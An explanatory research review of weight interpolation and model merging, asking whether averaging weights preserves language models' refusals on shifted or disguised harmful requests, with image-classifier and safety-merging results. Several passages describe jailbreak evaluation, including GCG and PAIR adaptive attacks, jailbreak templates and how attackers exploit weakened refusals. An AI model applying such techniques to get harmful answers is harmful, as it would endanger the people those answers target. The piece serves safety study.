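# Weight Interpolation and the Robustness of Aligned Behavior on Novel Inputs

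## What is averaged, and what counts as robust

Weight interpolation combines two versions of a neural network by averaging their parameters, the numbers set during training. It needs no data or further training, and the averaged network takes no more computation to run than either original. Computer-vision researchers adopted it because it made image classifiers more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reported gains of 1 to 9 percentage points over the original model. Developers of language models now use the same averaging to undo side effects of training, for example to restore safety that a model lost during training on medicine. But accuracy on unfamiliar pictures and refusal of unfamiliar requests are different properties, so an improvement in one is not yet evidence of an improvement in the other.

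### How a language model comes to refuse

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies and adds are its weights, or parameters. A small language model has about a billion of them.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error (the "loss"). The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Instruction training then gives it examples of questions with good answers. Safety training adds harmful requests paired with refusals, or human rankings of answers. The result is an aligned model, which developers usually release under a name ending in "Instruct", "Chat" or "IT".

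Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. If a hospital fine-tunes an aligned model on conversations between doctors and patients, the result is called a downstream model. To save compute, many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a compact correction, called an adapter, to add to them.

### The formula

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. Weight interpolation computes

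θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ_start + λ·θ_end

separately for every parameter. The mixing coefficient λ is the share of the later-trained model, so λ = 0 gives back the earlier model and λ = 1 the later one.

Suppose a network has only two weights, which are (0.40, −0.20) before some stage of training and (0.60, 0.20) afterwards. At λ = 0.25, the first merged weight is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45, and the second is 0.75 × (−0.20) + 0.25 × 0.20 = −0.10. At λ = 0.5, the merged weights are (0.50, 0.00).

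Averaging the weights does not average the behavior. Suppose this tiny network multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. For an input of 1, the earlier model outputs −0.08 and the later one 0.12, which average to 0.02, but the half-and-half model outputs 0.50 × 0.00 = 0. When a merged model has a billion weights and dozens of layers, nobody can tell from the formula what it will do with a given request, so someone has to test it.

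Averaging weights makes sense only for networks with identical architecture, and it usually works well only for networks with a common ancestor. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software library for merging, lists both as requirements for simple averaging. Two networks trained from different random starting weights may store the same skill in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated numbers. Networks with a common ancestor keep the layout they inherited, and the loss usually stays low along the straight line between their weights. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats this property, called linear mode connectivity, as the main reason merging succeeds. Methods for merging unrelated networks, which Crisostomi's thesis *Model Merging* (2026) covers in a separate part, have to match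 up the two layouts before averaging.

### Task vectors

Much of the literature describes the same operation in other words. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and call the difference a task vector, τ = θ_end − θ_start. In the example above, τ = (0.20, 0.40). They then add the vector back at some strength λ. Multiplying out shows that this is interpolation:

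θ_start + λτ = θ_start + λθ_end − λθ_start = (1 − λ)·θ_start + λ·θ_end

With λ = 0.25 the sum is (0.40, −0.20) + (0.05, 0.10) = (0.45, −0.10), as before. The identity holds only if the vector is added to the model it was measured from.

Task vectors can also be used to extrapolate rather than average, producing a model that lies outside the line segment between the original and fine-tuned models. A negative λ does this by moving the original model away from what the fine-tuning taught. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

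With several vectors the bookkeeping gets less obvious. Adding two of them gives

θ_start + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)·θ_start + λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂

If both coefficients are 0.5, the starting model drops out and the result is the plain average of the two fine-tuned models. If both are 0.8, the starting model has a share of −0.6, so the result is no longer an average. Adding two skills at 0.8 is therefore quite different from adding a single skill at 0.8.

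### Three set-ups

Papers on merging and safety often cite one another as if they had studied one thing. They have studied at least three.

**(a) A pretrained model with its aligned version.** In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) interpolated between pretrained and aligned models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families, hoping to correct the overconfidence that alignment training causes. In their notation, λ = 0 is the pretrained model and λ = 1 is the aligned one. Performance collapsed when they raised λ above 1.

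**(b) An aligned model with a model fine-tuned from it.** Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless. To counter this, Farn, Su and colleagues (*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, 2024) fine-tuned aligned models on reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use, then averaged each result with the aligned model it started from.

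**(c) Separate fine-tunes of one model.** Here neither model is an earlier version of the other. Goddard and colleagues, for instance, merged the chat version of Llama-2-7B with Meditron-7B, a medical model built on the same pretrained Llama. Only the chat model had gone through Llama's safety training.

The formula is the same in all three cases, but changing λ affects safety differently in each. Lowering λ removes safety training when interpolating between a pretrained and an aligned model, and restores it when interpolating between an aligned and a downstream model. Between siblings, the effect depends on what each sibling learned. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) makes a related distinction about training: when developers first align a pretrained model, the danger is that it forgets what it knew, whereas further training of an aligned model mostly brings alignment goals into conflict.

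The task-vector identity helps to sort the studies. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a mathematics skill to an aligned model at strengths from 0.2 to 1.0. In its plain linear form, this is set-up (b) with the mathematics fine-tune as the downstream model. At strength 1.0, the result is the fine-tune itself, with no averaging.

The papers also use terms differently. Hu and colleagues use "base" for the pretrained model, while Farn and colleagues and Ma and colleagues use it for the aligned one, so "closer to the base" means less safety training in the first paper and more in the other two. Papers also differ in which model the coefficient weights. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) dilute an adapter that carries some behavior with a second adapter, and λ is the second adapter's share. They also rescale the second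 adapter to the size of the first before averaging the two.

### Other ways to merge

Three alternatives to the straight average turn up again and again in the experiments.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc between two weight vectors, while linear interpolation follows a straight line. For example, the linear midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, while the SLERP midpoint is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. SLERP keeps the length constant only if the two original vectors are equally long. *SimMerge* (2026) applies both methods layer by layer, which is common practice. When the two models' weight vectors point in nearly the same direction, the methods give almost the same result.

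*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, often the top 20%, and resets the rest to zero. For each parameter, it then checks whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE. The method deletes a random share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which leaves the expected total change unchanged. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes, sometimes 99%, with little loss of skill. DARE prepares task vectors for merging but does not combine them, so papers often pair it with TIES under the name DARE-TIES.

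### Which behaviors count

Researchers test refusal more than any other aligned behavior because it is the easiest to score. The model either helps with the harmful request or it doesn't. Three other behaviors also matter here.

Honesty means giving answers the model has grounds for and admitting when it has none. It is one of the three usual alignment goals, along with helpfulness and harmlessness.

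A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers measure the mismatch as expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect. Unlike the other properties discussed here, calibration tends to get worse with alignment training. On a test of general knowledge, Hu and colleagues measured an error of 0.02 for the pretrained Gemma-3-12B and 0.53 for its aligned version. A merge that perfectly preserved the aligned model's behavior would also preserve its poor calibration.

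Refusing a harmful request and judging how harmful it is are separate skills. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) trained one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse manipulative requests and another to sort medical questions by level of harm. A model that refuses everything containing the word "overdose" would do tolerably at the first task but fail the second.

### Which inputs count as novel, and how to score them

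An input can differ from the training examples because of a natural shift or because it is a jailbreak. A natural shift arises without anyone trying to defeat the model, as when a user writes in Swahili or a dangerous question comes up during an ordinary programming job. A jailbreak is written to get a forbidden answer, perhaps by wrapping the request in a story or adding apparent nonsense that switches off the refusal. Image research gives a reason to treat the two separately, since *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that resistance to artificial alterations of a picture predicts resistance to natural shifts weakly at best. Whether the same is true of refusal in language models is an open question, but it would be rash to assume that resistance to jailbreaks reliably predicts resistance to natural shifts.

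A good deal of testing also involves almost no novelty. Farn and colleagues give their models undisguised harmful requests and leave jailbreaks to future work. Such requests probably don't differ much from the models' safety training data, but developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders can't check.

The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a compliant, harmful answer. A lower ASR means a safer model. Ma and colleagues gave the aligned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 harmful requests and measured an ASR of 0.20, or about 80 harmful answers. Despite its name, ASR can be measured without an attack, as Farn and colleagues do with undisguised requests.

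The ASR also depends on how answers are judged. Ma and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if two automatic classifiers both flag it, because Llama Guard, one of the two, gave rates 10 to 40 points higher when used alone. The joint verdict matched their own on 84 of the 100 answers they labeled by hand. Farn and colleagues use a different classifier, WildGuard. An ASR of 0.10 in one paper and 0.15 in another may therefore not indicate which model is safer, so comparisons are useful only within a single study.

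A useless model can also have a low ASR. Ma and colleagues point out that a merged model that has lost its abilities may refuse everything and look safe, so they report a capability score next to every safety score. That score would reveal a broken model, but not one that can still solve equations yet refuses to help with chemistry homework. To detect this problem, a tester needs to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down, using questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

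Finally, tests differ in strength. In a static test, the model gets a fixed list of harmful questions, once each. An adaptive test lets an attacker search for wordings that work on the particular model under test. Ma and colleagues use two adaptive attacks: GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that breaks its refusal, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. They also try six published jailbreak templates on each request and count a success if any one works. This is a harder test than asking once, but the templates don't adapt to the model. An adaptive ASR always depends on the attacker's budget, and a bigger budget can raise it but not lower it.

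### The question

Whether weight interpolation helps or harms robustness depends on the set-up, the behavior and the kind of novel input. Farn and colleagues' results support the view that averaging preserves aligned behavior, since mixing the aligned model back in restores most of the refusals that fine-tuning removed. Hu and colleagues warn that averaging could instead dilute it, because weights from a model without full safety training could weaken the guardrails of the model they are mixed into. Zhou and Rodolà's experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the other model, because a behavior tends to survive the merge if both models carry it and to fade if only one does.

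## The image-classifier result and the condition behind it

The hope that averaging weights makes a model more robust goes back to a 2021 experiment on image classifiers. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues took a model that classified unfamiliar pictures well, fine-tuned it on one collection of photographs, and averaged its weights from before and after the fine-tuning. The averaged model outperformed both originals on new photographs like those in the collection and on unfamiliar pictures. They called the method WiSE-FT, short for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning".

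### The experiment

Their main model was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, the other half turns a text into a list of the same length, and training makes the lists for a matching image and caption similar. CLIP can then classify images without further training. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was given no labeled examples of the task.

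Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs in a thousand categories. Training started from the zero-shot classifier and could change every weight. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five test sets that use ImageNet categories but contain different kinds of pictures.

| Test set | Contents | Zero-shot (λ = 0) | Average (λ = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (λ = 1) |
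|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs like those used in fine-tuning | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older network got wrong | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
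| Mean of the five shifted sets | | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 percentage points and lowered it on the shifted sets by 4.8. Averaging the weights kept the whole ImageNet gain and raised accuracy on the shifted sets above its level before fine-tuning.

The exact value of λ mattered little. Wortsman and colleagues tested it in steps of 0.05, and every value from 0.45 to 0.75 produced a model that beat both originals on both ImageNet and the shifted mean. The shifted mean peaked at 77.4 with λ = 0.35, and ImageNet accuracy peaked at 87.1 with λ between 0.6 and 0.7. They recommend λ = 0.5 when nothing is known about future inputs.

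### Effective robustness

A classifier can score well on unfamiliar pictures just because it is accurate in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues give an example with two models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted test, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost 5.

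To separate the two things, they plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers and found that accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2. A line fitted through such points (on a logit scale) gives a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model whose standard accuracy is x. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

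If the line predicted 70% for the first model above and 78% for the second, their effective robustness would be +5 and −2 points. An ordinary classifier has a value near zero, however accurate it is. Because effective robustness can rise while both accuracies fall, Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces.

WiSE-FT does well on both measures. The averaged and the fine-tuned CLIP differ by only 0.6 points on ImageNet, so the baseline predicts nearly the same shifted accuracy for both, and most of the 8.3-point gap in their shifted accuracy is effective robustness. Such gains were unusual. Among the 204 models Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. According to Wortsman and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP was the first model with substantial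 effective robustness on all five shifted sets. Ordinary fine-tuning removed much of that robustness.

A developer who tests only on familiar pictures won't notice the loss. Wortsman and colleagues compared fine-tuning runs that differed only in the learning rate, the size of each training step. Two runs that ended 0.3 points apart on ImageNet could be as much as 8 points apart on the shifted sets. Refusal could have a similar blind spot. A developer could expose it by fitting a line through many aligned models' refusal rates on plain and disguised requests, then checking whether a merged model lies above or below that line.

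### Why the average can beat both models

The result is easiest to understand when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. Write g(x) for the numbers that the frozen part of CLIP computes from image x, and W for the weights of the last layer. The scores for the categories are then g(x)ᵀW, and

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − λ)·W_start + λ·W_end] = (1 − λ)·g(x)ᵀW_start + λ·g(x)ᵀW_end

Here averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' scores. (The two-weight network in the previous section behaved differently because both of the weights it multiplied together had changed.) In this setting the half-and-half model reached 75.9 on the shifted sets, against 73.4 for the zero-shot model and 72.6 for the fine-tuned one. So a good part of the benefit is the familiar one of combining two classifiers' scores, which requires no special property of deep networks.

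Combining two models helps if they make different mistakes and the one that is right tends to be more confident. Wortsman and colleagues found evidence of both. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models often disagreed on pictures that one of them classified correctly. They measured confidence by the margin between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The zero-shot model had larger margins on shifted pictures, and the fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet. When the two disagreed about a shifted picture, the average matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often than the fine-tuned model's. The exception was ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates ImageNet.

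The average can also be right when both models are wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) observed this on all five shifted sets in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. In their example, two models trained on pictures of black dogs indoors, spotted cows on grass and brown camels on sand are shown a brown dog on grass. One model relies on shape and background, and gives dog, cow and camel the scores (0.4, 0.6, 0). The other relies on shape and fur, and gives (0.4, 0, 0.6). The first answers "cow" and the second "camel", but the average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which gives "dog". Averaging halves the scores for cow and camel because each comes from only one model, but the score for dog stays the same because both models use shape.

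Lin and colleagues also qualify the argument from confidence. They found that fine-tuned CLIP was badly overconfident on shifted pictures, so its errors weigh too heavily in the average. When they fine-tuned it with techniques that curb overconfidence before averaging, mean accuracy on shifted pictures rose by about 1.9 points. The two findings can both hold because Wortsman and colleagues compared one model's margins with the other's, using last-layer fine-tuning, whereas Lin and colleagues compared each model's confidence with its own accuracy.

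When fine-tuning changes every layer, the algebra above no longer applies, and the explanation becomes more tentative. Wortsman and colleagues report two observations, which held on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. The first is that accuracy along the path never dropped below the straight line between the two endpoints:

acc(θ(λ)) ≥ (1 − λ)·acc(θ_start) + λ·acc(θ_end), for every λ from 0 to 1

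Using the later model for a random share λ of the pictures and the earlier model for the rest gives the right-hand side without merging. At λ = 0.5 this would score 71.0 on the shifted sets, while the merged model scored 76.9. The second observation is that at some λ the merged model did at least as well as the better of the two original models.

Both are measurements on particular models and test sets, not theorems. Because they concern accuracy, they don't show whether a path without loss barriers (stretches where the loss rises) also preserves a behavior such as refusal.

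### Later experiments

WiSE-FT has held up well enough that researchers still compare new methods with it. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) includes it as a comparison, but the ImageNet figures come from the original paper, so they aren't a fresh test. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds new data. Its fine-tuning method alone scored 63.2 on shifted images, better than an older method plus averaging (62.3), and averaging with the pretrained weights raised that score only to 63.5. Averaging apparently helps less when the fine-tuning method is better.

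The most striking confirmation comes from robotics. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models that control a robot arm on 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task, such as wiping a whiteboard or putting plates in a rack. Existing fine-tuning methods succeeded 70–80% of the time in the demonstration setting, but only 30–50% of the time with new objects, backgrounds or camera angles. Under the changed conditions, the averaged models succeeded close to 80% of the time on the whiteboard and more than 60% on the plates, better than either the pretrained or the fine-tuned model. The test was fairly strict because the researchers chose λ on one changed scene and measured success on two others.

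Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, examined nine versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. For some of them, no point on the path beat the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A. Wortsman and colleagues' second observation therefore depends on how the fine-tuning went, even with the same earlier model and test set.

### What the earlier model contributes

In the main CLIP experiment, the earlier model already classified 76.6% of ImageNet correctly without any ImageNet training, and it did better than the fine-tuned model on shifted images. Mixing its weights back in therefore moved the fine-tuned model toward one that handled the novel inputs well.

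In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) show that averaging can hurt when the zero-shot model is poor at the task. They applied WiSE-FT with λ = 0.5 to a smaller CLIP on two tasks. For DomainNet, they fine-tuned on photographs and tested on sketches, paintings and clip art. Zero-shot CLIP is strong there, and averaging helped. For iWildCam, the model had to identify species in wildlife photographs from unfamiliar places. Zero-shot CLIP is poor at this, and averaging made the fine-tuned model worse. The table compares their results with others from the original WiSE-FT paper, all on shifted inputs.

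| Task and model | Source | Earlier model | Average (λ = 0.5) | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ImageNet shifts, CLIP | Wortsman and colleagues | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |
| Five ImageNet shifts, BASIC-L | Wortsman and colleagues | 84.1 | 83.4 | 76.3 |
| Five ImageNet shifts, JFT model | Wortsman and colleagues | 65.3 | 72.1 | 69.8 |
| DomainNet, CLIP | Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | 65.8 | 68.9 | 60.2 |
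| iWildCam, CLIP | Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | 12.7 | 31.1 | 36.4 |
| iWildCam, CLIP | Wortsman and colleagues | 15.5 | 46.1 | 39.9 |

(The iWildCam figures are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error, and the rest are accuracies. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues label the F1 score differently in their results with and without averaging, but the zero-shot value is identical in both, so the metric is probably the same.)

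BASIC-L, another model trained on images and captions, was so robust before fine-tuning that the half-and-half average fell slightly short of it, though a λ chosen after seeing the results reached 85.0. Averaging can therefore reduce robustness even in image classification, where the method became popular. The JFT model, pretrained on 300 million images, was less accurate on shifted pictures than its fine-tuned version. But its accuracy dropped much less between ImageNet and the shifted sets, by 7.6 points compared with 15.6 for the fine-tuned version, and the average benefited from including it.

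The two iWildCam rows are harder to reconcile. The earlier model was very weak in both, yet averaging lowered the score by 5.3 points in one and raised it by 6.2 in the other. The two groups used CLIP models of different sizes and fine-tuned them differently, and neither set out to explain the discrepancy. Averaging can therefore help even when the earlier model is weak, but the benefit is hard to count on.

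The robot experiments suggest how a pretrained model that is weak at a new task might still contribute to a merge. In simulation, merged models very close to the pretrained one almost never completed the task, while those nearer the fine-tuned one outperformed the fine-tuned model under changed conditions. The pretrained model presumably supplied general abilities, such as handling objects in unfamiliar positions, and the fine-tuned one supplied the ability to apply them to the task. The benefit also grew with the breadth of pretraining. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues compared models pretrained on 20,000 recorded episodes, on about 76,000, and on those plus a larger private collection, and averaging helped most with the last. The earlier model must therefore have some ability that helps on the novel inputs. It doesn't strictly have to do the task already, though the result is most dependable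 when it can.

### Applying the condition to refusal

When the two models are a pretrained language model and its aligned version, the roles are reversed, because the earlier model is worse at refusing both plain and disguised harmful requests. It may decline some of them, since its training text can include refusals, but it has little refusal behavior to contribute to the interpolated model.

By analogy with the robots, it might contribute something else, such as a broader grasp of language that helps the merged model recognize disguised harmful requests. This would require safety training to have damaged that grasp, and recognizing such a request doesn't by itself make a model refuse it.

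A toy example with invented numbers shows how much the reversal matters. Suppose each model gives each input a single score. A positive score means a correct label or a refusal, and a negative one means a wrong label or a harmful answer. Suppose also that the merged model's score is the weighted average of the other two, as it would be if training had changed only the last layer:

s(λ) = (1 − λ)·s_start + λ·s_end

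| Input | Earlier model | Later model | Average (λ = 0.5) | Positive when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted image | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 | λ < 2/3 |
| Plain harmful request | −2 | +4 | +1 | λ > 1/3 |
| Disguised harmful request | −2 | +0.5 | −0.75 | λ > 0.8 |

For the image, the earlier model's correct output outweighs the later model's. For the plain request, the score is −2(1 − λ) + 4λ = 6λ − 2, which is positive when λ exceeds 1/3. For the disguised request, it is 2.5λ − 2, which is positive only when λ exceeds 0.8. When λ is between 1/3 and 0.8, the merged model refuses the plain request but complies with the disguised one, so it would pass a safety test made up of plain requests.

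The example leaves out several complications. Real scores don't change in a straight line when training has altered every layer, and image accuracy along the path was usually better than a straight line would predict. The true threshold for a disguised request could therefore be lower or higher than 0.8. A single score also can't reproduce the case of the brown dog, because the average of two negative numbers is always negative, but a language model chooses among many next words, so a refusal that came second in both models could in principle come first in the average. The signs also change if the earlier model is the aligned one, as when a developer averages it with its downstream version.

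The image results also come from inputs that nobody designed to cause failure. Wortsman and colleagues deliberately excluded adversarial examples because they thought natural shifts better represent the world "when no active adversary is present". Their closest test was ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because one older network had misclassified them. Nobody altered the photographs or searched for ones that would fool CLIP. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) did test weight averaging against attacks, but it started with a classifier already trained to resist them and fine-tuned it against several kinds of attack before merging. The models it averaged therefore already had the resistance that the researchers wanted in the merged model.

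Averaging looks less favorable in the toy example when an attacker chooses the wording of the requests. If the pretrained model scores −2 on every harmful request, the merged model refuses only when the aligned model's score is above 2(1 − λ)/λ. At λ = 1 that threshold is zero, so the attacker has to find a wording that makes the aligned model comply. The threshold rises to about 0.2 at λ = 0.9 and to 2 at λ = 0.5, where the attacker can succeed with wordings that the aligned model would still refuse.

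## The view that averaging preserves aligned behavior

Averaging looks most promising as a repair when a developer has fine-tuned an aligned model and unintentionally weakened its refusals. In this case, set-up (b), the aligned model corresponds to zero-shot CLIP in WiSE-FT. A set of medical conversations contains no requests for malware, just as a set of photographs contains no sketches. In both cases the earlier model handled the missing inputs well until fine-tuning on other data made it worse. Moving the weights part of the way back should therefore restore the refusals and, if the image results carry over, do so without losing much medical skill.

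### Averaging a downstream model with its aligned original

Farn and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model separately on four harmless tasks: step-by-step reasoning, conversations between patients and doctors, programming, and calling software tools. For the first three, they drew 10,000 examples, set aside a tenth for validation and trained for 500 steps. They had less tool-use data, so they trained on it for only 200 steps. They repeated every run with three random seeds and report the mean.

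Farn and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, so averaging multiplies the adapter's correction by a fraction λ. They tried every λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that scored best on the task's validation set, without considering safety.

They then gave the models two lists of undisguised harmful requests, AdvBench (520 instructions) and HEx-PHI (330, spread evenly over 11 categories such as malware and fraud). The classifier WildGuard judged the answers. The table gives the ASR in percent.

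| Model and task | AdvBench: aligned | Fine-tuned | Averaged | HEx-PHI: aligned | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning | 0.00 | 4.25 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 12.41 | 6.38 |
| Llama, medicine | 0.00 | 30.06 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 38.85 | 4.06 |
| Llama, code | 0.00 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 11.67 | 4.27 |
| Llama, tools | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.22 | 3.45 | 2.44 |
| Gemma, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
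| Gemma, medicine | 0.58 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 1.92 | 1.21 |
| Gemma, code | 0.58 | 2.76 | 1.73 | 0.00 | 5.76 | 3.03 |
| Gemma, tools | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 0.38 | 2.44 | 1.03 | 9.09 | 17.88 | 12.32 |
| Qwen, medicine | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 9.09 | 12.42 | 11.11 |
| Qwen, code | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 9.09 | 7.98 | 7.88 |
| Qwen, tools | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 9.09 | 8.08 | 9.39 |

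The medical Llama is the striking case. After fine-tuning it gave harmful answers to about 156 of the 520 AdvBench requests, and after averaging to fewer than two. Across the whole table, averaging lowered the ASR in 11 of the 12 AdvBench comparisons and 10 of the 12 on HEx-PHI. It also raised the task score in 9 of the 12 cases. Llama's reasoning accuracy, for example, was 61.3% before fine-tuning, 67.8% after it and 69.2% for the average, so the merged model beat both originals, as in WiSE-FT. (For medicine and tool use the task score measures only how closely an answer resembles a reference answer.)

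Averaging only partly repaired Llama on HEx-PHI, the harder list. It undid 92% of the rise in Llama's rate after medical training, but 71% after code, 54% after reasoning and 45% after tool use. The other two models' AdvBench rates never rose above 3%, which left less to repair, so the case rests heavily on Llama. Averaging also brings back the aligned model's weaknesses. Training on tool use happened to lower Qwen's HEx-PHI rate from 9.09% to 8.08%, and averaging raised it to 9.39%.

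Farn and colleagues compared averaging with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. On the medical Llama, both did much worse than averaging, and the AdvBench rate stayed above 22%. On Llama's reasoning task, both raised the rate from about 4% to more than 15%. On the medical Qwen, both did better than averaging, with HEx-PHI rates of 7.68% and 8.28% against 11.11%.

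These were weak baselines, though. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and the strongest decay setting of 0.5, weight decay shrinks the adapter's weights by 0.005% per step, or at most 2.5% over 500 steps. Averaging at λ = 0.5 halves the whole correction. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data would have been a stronger baseline, but Farn and colleagues considered only methods that need no extra data.

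They chose λ for medical skill without consulting the safety tests, so the low ASRs can't result from tuning to those tests. But choosing λ this way doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests. On the medical Llama, the HEx-PHI ASR was 24.26% with SLERP and 4.06% with the straight average. At equal λ the two methods should give nearly the same model, because 500 steps of LoRA training barely change the direction of the weights. The most likely explanation is that validation selected a larger λ for SLERP, whose medical score was half a point higher. If so, that small gain in resemblance to a doctor's answers came with a 20-point rise in ASR, which a developer watching only the medical score wouldn't have noticed.

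Other results support this view. Fine-tuning had made Llama worse at following instructions, and averaging nearly restored its original performance. Farn and colleagues also repeated the experiment on Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion. The smaller Qwens and the larger Gemma lost the most safety, so size alone doesn't predict the damage, but averaging reduced it at every size. The original Llama gave harmful answers in only three HEx-PHI categories, while the versions fine-tuned on reasoning and medicine did so in all 11. Averaging helped in most categories but made no difference in some.

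### Averaging before and after RLHF

Language-model researchers had earlier tried averaging to address the opposite problem, that alignment training makes a model worse at other tasks. Much of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a numerical reward, and the language model learns to produce answers with high reward. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained the small model OpenLLaMA-3B on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers. As the reward rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined too.

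One study averaged the weights of the models from just before and just after RLHF, and compared the result with many other ways of retaining skills, including early stopping, penalizing changes to the weights, LoRA, and training the new model to imitate the old one. All of them gave up some reward to retain skills, and averaging gave the best trade-off at nearly every setting. Mixing in four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data beat averaging only on reading comprehension.

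Lin and colleagues found that averaging at their recommended coefficient of 0.2 did not reduce reward, while heavier averaging did. Their printed formula makes 0.2 the share of the RLHF model (λ = 0.2). It would be surprising if so small a share kept the full reward, so 0.2 may instead be the earlier model's share (λ = 0.8).

The explanation they offer extends the argument about the brown dog and its overlapping features, which has the same first author. Suppose each of two models relies on n features, of which n_o are common to both, and each feature fails with probability p. A single model's accuracy is F((1 − p)·√n), where F is an increasing function. If both tasks draw on the same set of answers, the averaged model's accuracy is

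F((1 − p)·√2·n / √(n + n_o))

If the two models each have n = 10 features and share none, the factor multiplying (1 − p) rises from 3.16 to 4.47, because twenty different features are less likely to fail together than ten. If they share all ten, the factor stays at 3.16 and averaging does not help. Averaging also does not help if the tasks have no answers in common, because one model's features then carry no information about the other's task.

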